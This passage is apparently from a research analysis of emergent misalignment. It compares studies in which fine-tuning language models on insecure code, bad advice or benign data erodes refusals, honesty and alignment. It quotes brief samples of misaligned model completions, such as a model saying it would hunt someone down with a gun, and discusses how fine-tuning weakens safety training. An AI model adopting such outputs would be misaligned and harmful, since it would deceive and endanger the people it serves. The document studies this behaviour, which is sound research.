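The benchmark cannot separate the two effects as cleanly as the small refusal changes suggest. For four of its eight behaviours (dangerous content, weapons, abuse and hostility to humans), refusing counts as an aligned answer, so a model that stops refusing and complies scores as more misaligned. The dangerous-content prompts come from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and similar sets, which other teams use to measure attack success, so a rise in misalignment on those prompts is close to a rise in attack success. By that measure, the bad datasets did considerable damage, raising Ministral's rate of dangerous answers from about 10% before fine-tuning to about 68% afterwards.

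Ministral's refusal rate fell by only 6.3 points partly because the published figure averages over eight behaviours, and half of them, such as hallucination, give a model little reason to refuse. But averaging doesn't fully explain the small drop. If the figure weights the behaviours equally and every new dangerous or abusive answer had replaced a refusal, those two behaviours alone would have cut the rate by about 15 points. Many of the harmful answers must therefore have replaced safe replies that engaged with the request, unless Ministral began refusing more on other prompts. A separate refusal rate for dangerous requests would show which happened.

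The eight behaviours also tend to rise together. After the team removed the differences between datasets, one common factor explained 77.5% of the variation in the shifts, and the models that shifted most overall also tended to shift most on dangerous content (a rank correlation of 0.80). Deception and weapons followed the common factor least. A model prone to broad misalignment therefore tends to start answering dangerous requests too, at least when the training answers are bad. This seems at odds with the double dissociation in GPT-4o, but most of the EMERGE datasets teach bad advice, which is closer to dangerous content than insecure code is.

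EMERGE also shows how much a single misalignment rate can miss. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but their discrimination shift was 0.18. Across all runs, the standard rate correlated well with the size of the aggregate shift (rank correlation 0.84), but two runs with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour.

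### One seed and a low learning rate

Each of the 104 runs used a single random seed. The published confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, so they understate the uncertainty in comparing models with results as close as those of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all of their open models twice. Three of those models became misaligned on one seed but not the other, and the effect on Llama-3.1-70B was about twice as large on its second seed (+2.06) as on its first (+0.99).

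The learning rate of 0.00001 is half the rate Meta recommended for Llama-2 and a fifth of the rate in the harshest harmless-data experiments. But EMERGE multiplies its LoRA correction by about 11 instead of the more usual 2, so early in training each update moves the adapted weights about 5.7 times as far, comparable to a rate of about 0.00006 under the usual scaling. These settings were strong enough to change most of the models when the answers were bad.

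A lower learning rate can reduce broad misalignment without preventing the model from learning its task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of OpenAI's default rate, the gap in misalignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They also saved copies of the open models every few updates. In five of the seven runs that ended misaligned, the last copy with no significant gap had already learned at least 90% of the task.

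This result is more encouraging than the original insecure-code experiments, in which models kept improving at the task after the groups had diverged. But a gap too small to detect with 720 completions may still exist, and stopping early seems to have hidden some of the misalignment. Given hostile system prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained copy and 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. Stopping early also failed for models trained on bad medical advice, in which misalignment appeared, on average, after only 39% of the fall in training loss.

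### Two misaligned models out of twelve

Schreiber and Goldstein used fewer kinds of training data than EMERGE but a much wider range of model sizes, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. For their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on about 5,400 insecure programs and, separately, on secure ones. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment.

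The measure of emergent misalignment is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 and 4.42) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) had a significant gap on both seeds.

They subtract the secure version's result because training on secure code can lower alignment too. With no system prompt, 22% of the secure-trained DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned, and the share rose to 60–64% under prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the unfinished sentences are neutral because secure-trained models complete them in an aligned way. Openings such as "When my existence is threatened, I would" tend to lead to dark endings, so fine-tuning probably doesn't account for all of the 22%. But the rise under prompts about code suggests that training on harmless code changed the model, even though nothing in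 secure code implies ill intent.

The choice of comparison therefore affects how many models count as misaligned. "Two out of twelve" is how often insecure code did reliably more harm than secure code. By that measure, a model that both kinds of code damaged equally would have a gap of zero. EMERGE would count that damage because it compares each model with its own state before fine-tuning. The original 20% is simply the rate after training.

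The GPT-4o results contain the most direct comparison of the two effects. The figures are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful StrongREJECT requests refused | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Accuracy on a deception test | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Safety score on Machiavelli | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
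| Alignment of completed sentences | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its refusal score by about one point and its scores on the other measures by 13 to 23 points, relative to fine-tuning on secure code. Both results come from the same model, training run and controls, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. Every version scored at least 98% on the refusal test, so the test is probably too easy to reveal a mild weakening, and a harder one might show a larger drop. The replication also found less misalignment than the original experiment, with 7.5% of answers to the eight standard questions misaligned after insecure code and 0.2% after secure code.

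### Model size

Among these 13 models, larger ones tended to have a larger gap between their secure and insecure versions (correlation 0.67). EMERGE found no clear relation with size. Its most susceptible model has 14 billion weights, and Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B.

The two results are compatible, because EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion weights and the correlation depends on models above 200 billion. Below that size, Schreiber and Goldstein found no model with a consistent effect either. They also cite a 2025 study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned, though that trend could be chance. With so few large models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences, such as who trained the model. GPT-4o's figure of 200 billion weights is also an outside estimate.

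Whether small models become misaligned at all depends more on the training data than on their size. Bad medical advice significantly lowered alignment in all 12 open models, including the smallest, although larger models fell further (a correlation of 0.90). This fits EMERGE, where bad advice shifted small models' alignment and insecure code had little effect on the standard questions.

### Whether broad misalignment is only lost safety training

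*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues for a rival explanation that doesn't require the model to infer malice. Fine-tuning on insecure code weakens what the model learned in post-training, so the base model's tendency to continue malicious text returns. Giordani therefore considers the word "emergent" misleading. On this account, broad misalignment and weakened refusals would both result from the same loss of post-training.

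Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. The base and insecure versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people, while the chat model gave it a much lower one. When continuing "I wish I could", the chat model strongly favoured words like "help", while the other two spread probability across more words, including "erase" and "control". This shows that the insecure model resembles the base model in some respects, but not that fine-tuning removed what chat training had added, since learning a new malicious character would also make malicious words more probable.

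Giordani then compared how the chat model learns from two datasets with identical answers, the silent insecure code and the educational control. Gradients for examples from the same dataset mostly pointed in similar directions, while those for examples from different datasets were at right angles or opposed. Giordani reads this as a sign that the model picks up the intent behind the request.

The opposition between the gradients may come from the calculation, because Giordani subtracted an average from them before comparing them. If that average covers both datasets and each contributes equally, the two groups' averages become exact opposites no matter how similar they were. For example, if the gradients were single numbers and the groups averaged 10 and 9, subtracting the overall average of 9.5 would leave 0.5 and −0.5. Nadaf kept the shared part when measuring a smaller Qwen model and found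 that the first training steps on the two datasets had almost the same effect. Giordani's result is still evidence that the request changes what the model learns, but it probably exaggerates the difference, and Giordani does not claim that it proves erosion.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results support erosion as an account of what all fine-tuning does, but give little evidence about what insecure code adds. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during insecure fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.60), and model size did not explain this. But a higher starting score leaves more room to fall, and chance variation in the starting score alone would produce some negative correlation with the change. More importantly, the starting score did not predict the gap between the secure and insecure versions (−0.15, indistinguishable from zero). Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge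 in an appendix that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm on top.

Fine-tuning seems to do more than uncover the base model, because misaligned models and their base models show only a weak tendency to misbehave on the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared seven misaligned models with their base models on 320 questions designed to test for harm. All seven had average scores that differed significantly from those of their base models. The correlation across questions averaged only about 0.30, which means that the base model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. Scores also differed with the narrow training data, whereas a return to one base model would produce nearly the same scores whatever the data.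 The correlation is not zero, though, so some of what the base model learned does seem to survive in the misaligned one.

The hardest cases for the erosion account to explain are models that never had safety training, such as the base model in the *Nature* experiments by Betley and colleagues, which became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code but not on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein add independent evidence from base models by having them complete unfinished sentences, which doesn't require the code-like template that the earlier test needed. Insecure code did significantly more harm than secure code to DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, but on only one of two seeds for each model.

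Safety training might still make the effect larger. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 between its secure and insecure versions, about twice the 1.82 of its base model, which would fit an effect that is half erosion and half something else. Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern, with a significant gap on one of two seeds for its base version and on neither for its chat version. Base models may also learn ordinary decency from human writing and lose it in fine-tuning, but that kind of erosion would not be the undoing of post-training.

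GPT-4o kept almost all of its refusals while becoming much less honest. This is also hard to explain if broad misalignment comes from fine-tuning wearing away safety training, since safety training teaches refusals directly and they should weaken early. Jailbreak fine-tuning does remove refusals, so by that explanation it should have caused the same broad misalignment, but it did not.

### Why these benign controls did so little damage

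The controls' average shift of −0.016 on dangerous content seems hard to reconcile with earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples made a chat model answer most harmful requests. Rim and colleagues (2025), whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found an intermediate effect, with harmful responses increasing by 6.51% after benign fine-tuning.

Averages can hide damage in EMERGE. A control run that raised dangerous content by 0.40 and changed nothing else would have an aggregate shift of only 0.05. All but one of the controls stayed below 0.090, so their aggregate shifts don't rule out such a rise. The average for dangerous content across the control runs is a better check. The original models gave dangerous answers only about 6% of the time, so most control runs had little room to improve and offset a large rise in others. Widespread erosion would have raised that average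 noticeably, but a few bad runs might not have.

**Training method.** The largest refusal losses came from training all the weights at a high learning rate in small batches. EMERGE used LoRA and went through each dataset once in batches of about 16,000 tokens, which would make about 110 updates for 6,000 examples averaging 300 tokens. Harmless data badly weakened the released Llama-3.1's refusals in LoRA runs of 1,250 updates but did no damage in runs of 25. The number of updates is therefore probably part of the explanation, though 110 updates on bad answers were evidently enough to do harm.

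Alpaca and Dolly often contain short, bare answers that a chat model would not write. The aligned answers in EMERGE's controls are probably closer to what the models would already say, particularly on careers, medicine or law, so training on them requires little change. The controls improved slightly on deception (a shift of −0.114), which suggests that some of the data reinforced good behaviour.

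Zhang and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found a result that also fits this explanation. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Upvoted chemistry answers imply no ill will, but people write them in a style very different from a chat model's. Some may describe hazardous procedures, which would weaken the comparison.

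The test prompts probably explain less. Only about a fifth of the prompts in EMERGE's dangerous-content set come from AdvBench, on which fine-tuned models can look safe while failing elsewhere. The set also includes requests placed inside a scenario, which are harder to refuse. However, two choices lower EMERGE's figures. It counts only answers that contain seriously harmful material, whereas some refusal studies count every unsafe reply. It also leaves out prompts on the subject of the training data, where refusals may weaken most.

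All eight starting models had their developers' full post-training, and the oldest dates from December 2024, whereas the refusal studies mostly used Llama-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small models from 2024. Some of those studies first gave their models an extra round of training on flat refusals, which made Llama-3.1 easier to damage with a little LoRA training. Newer models may keep their refusals better, as the small dangerous-content shifts in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B suggest, but no one has yet tested them with the harsh training that broke the older models. The experiments that used harsh training on harmless data also don't report how their models answered the eight standard questions, so it is unknown whether a model that loses most of its refusals that way also becomes malicious.
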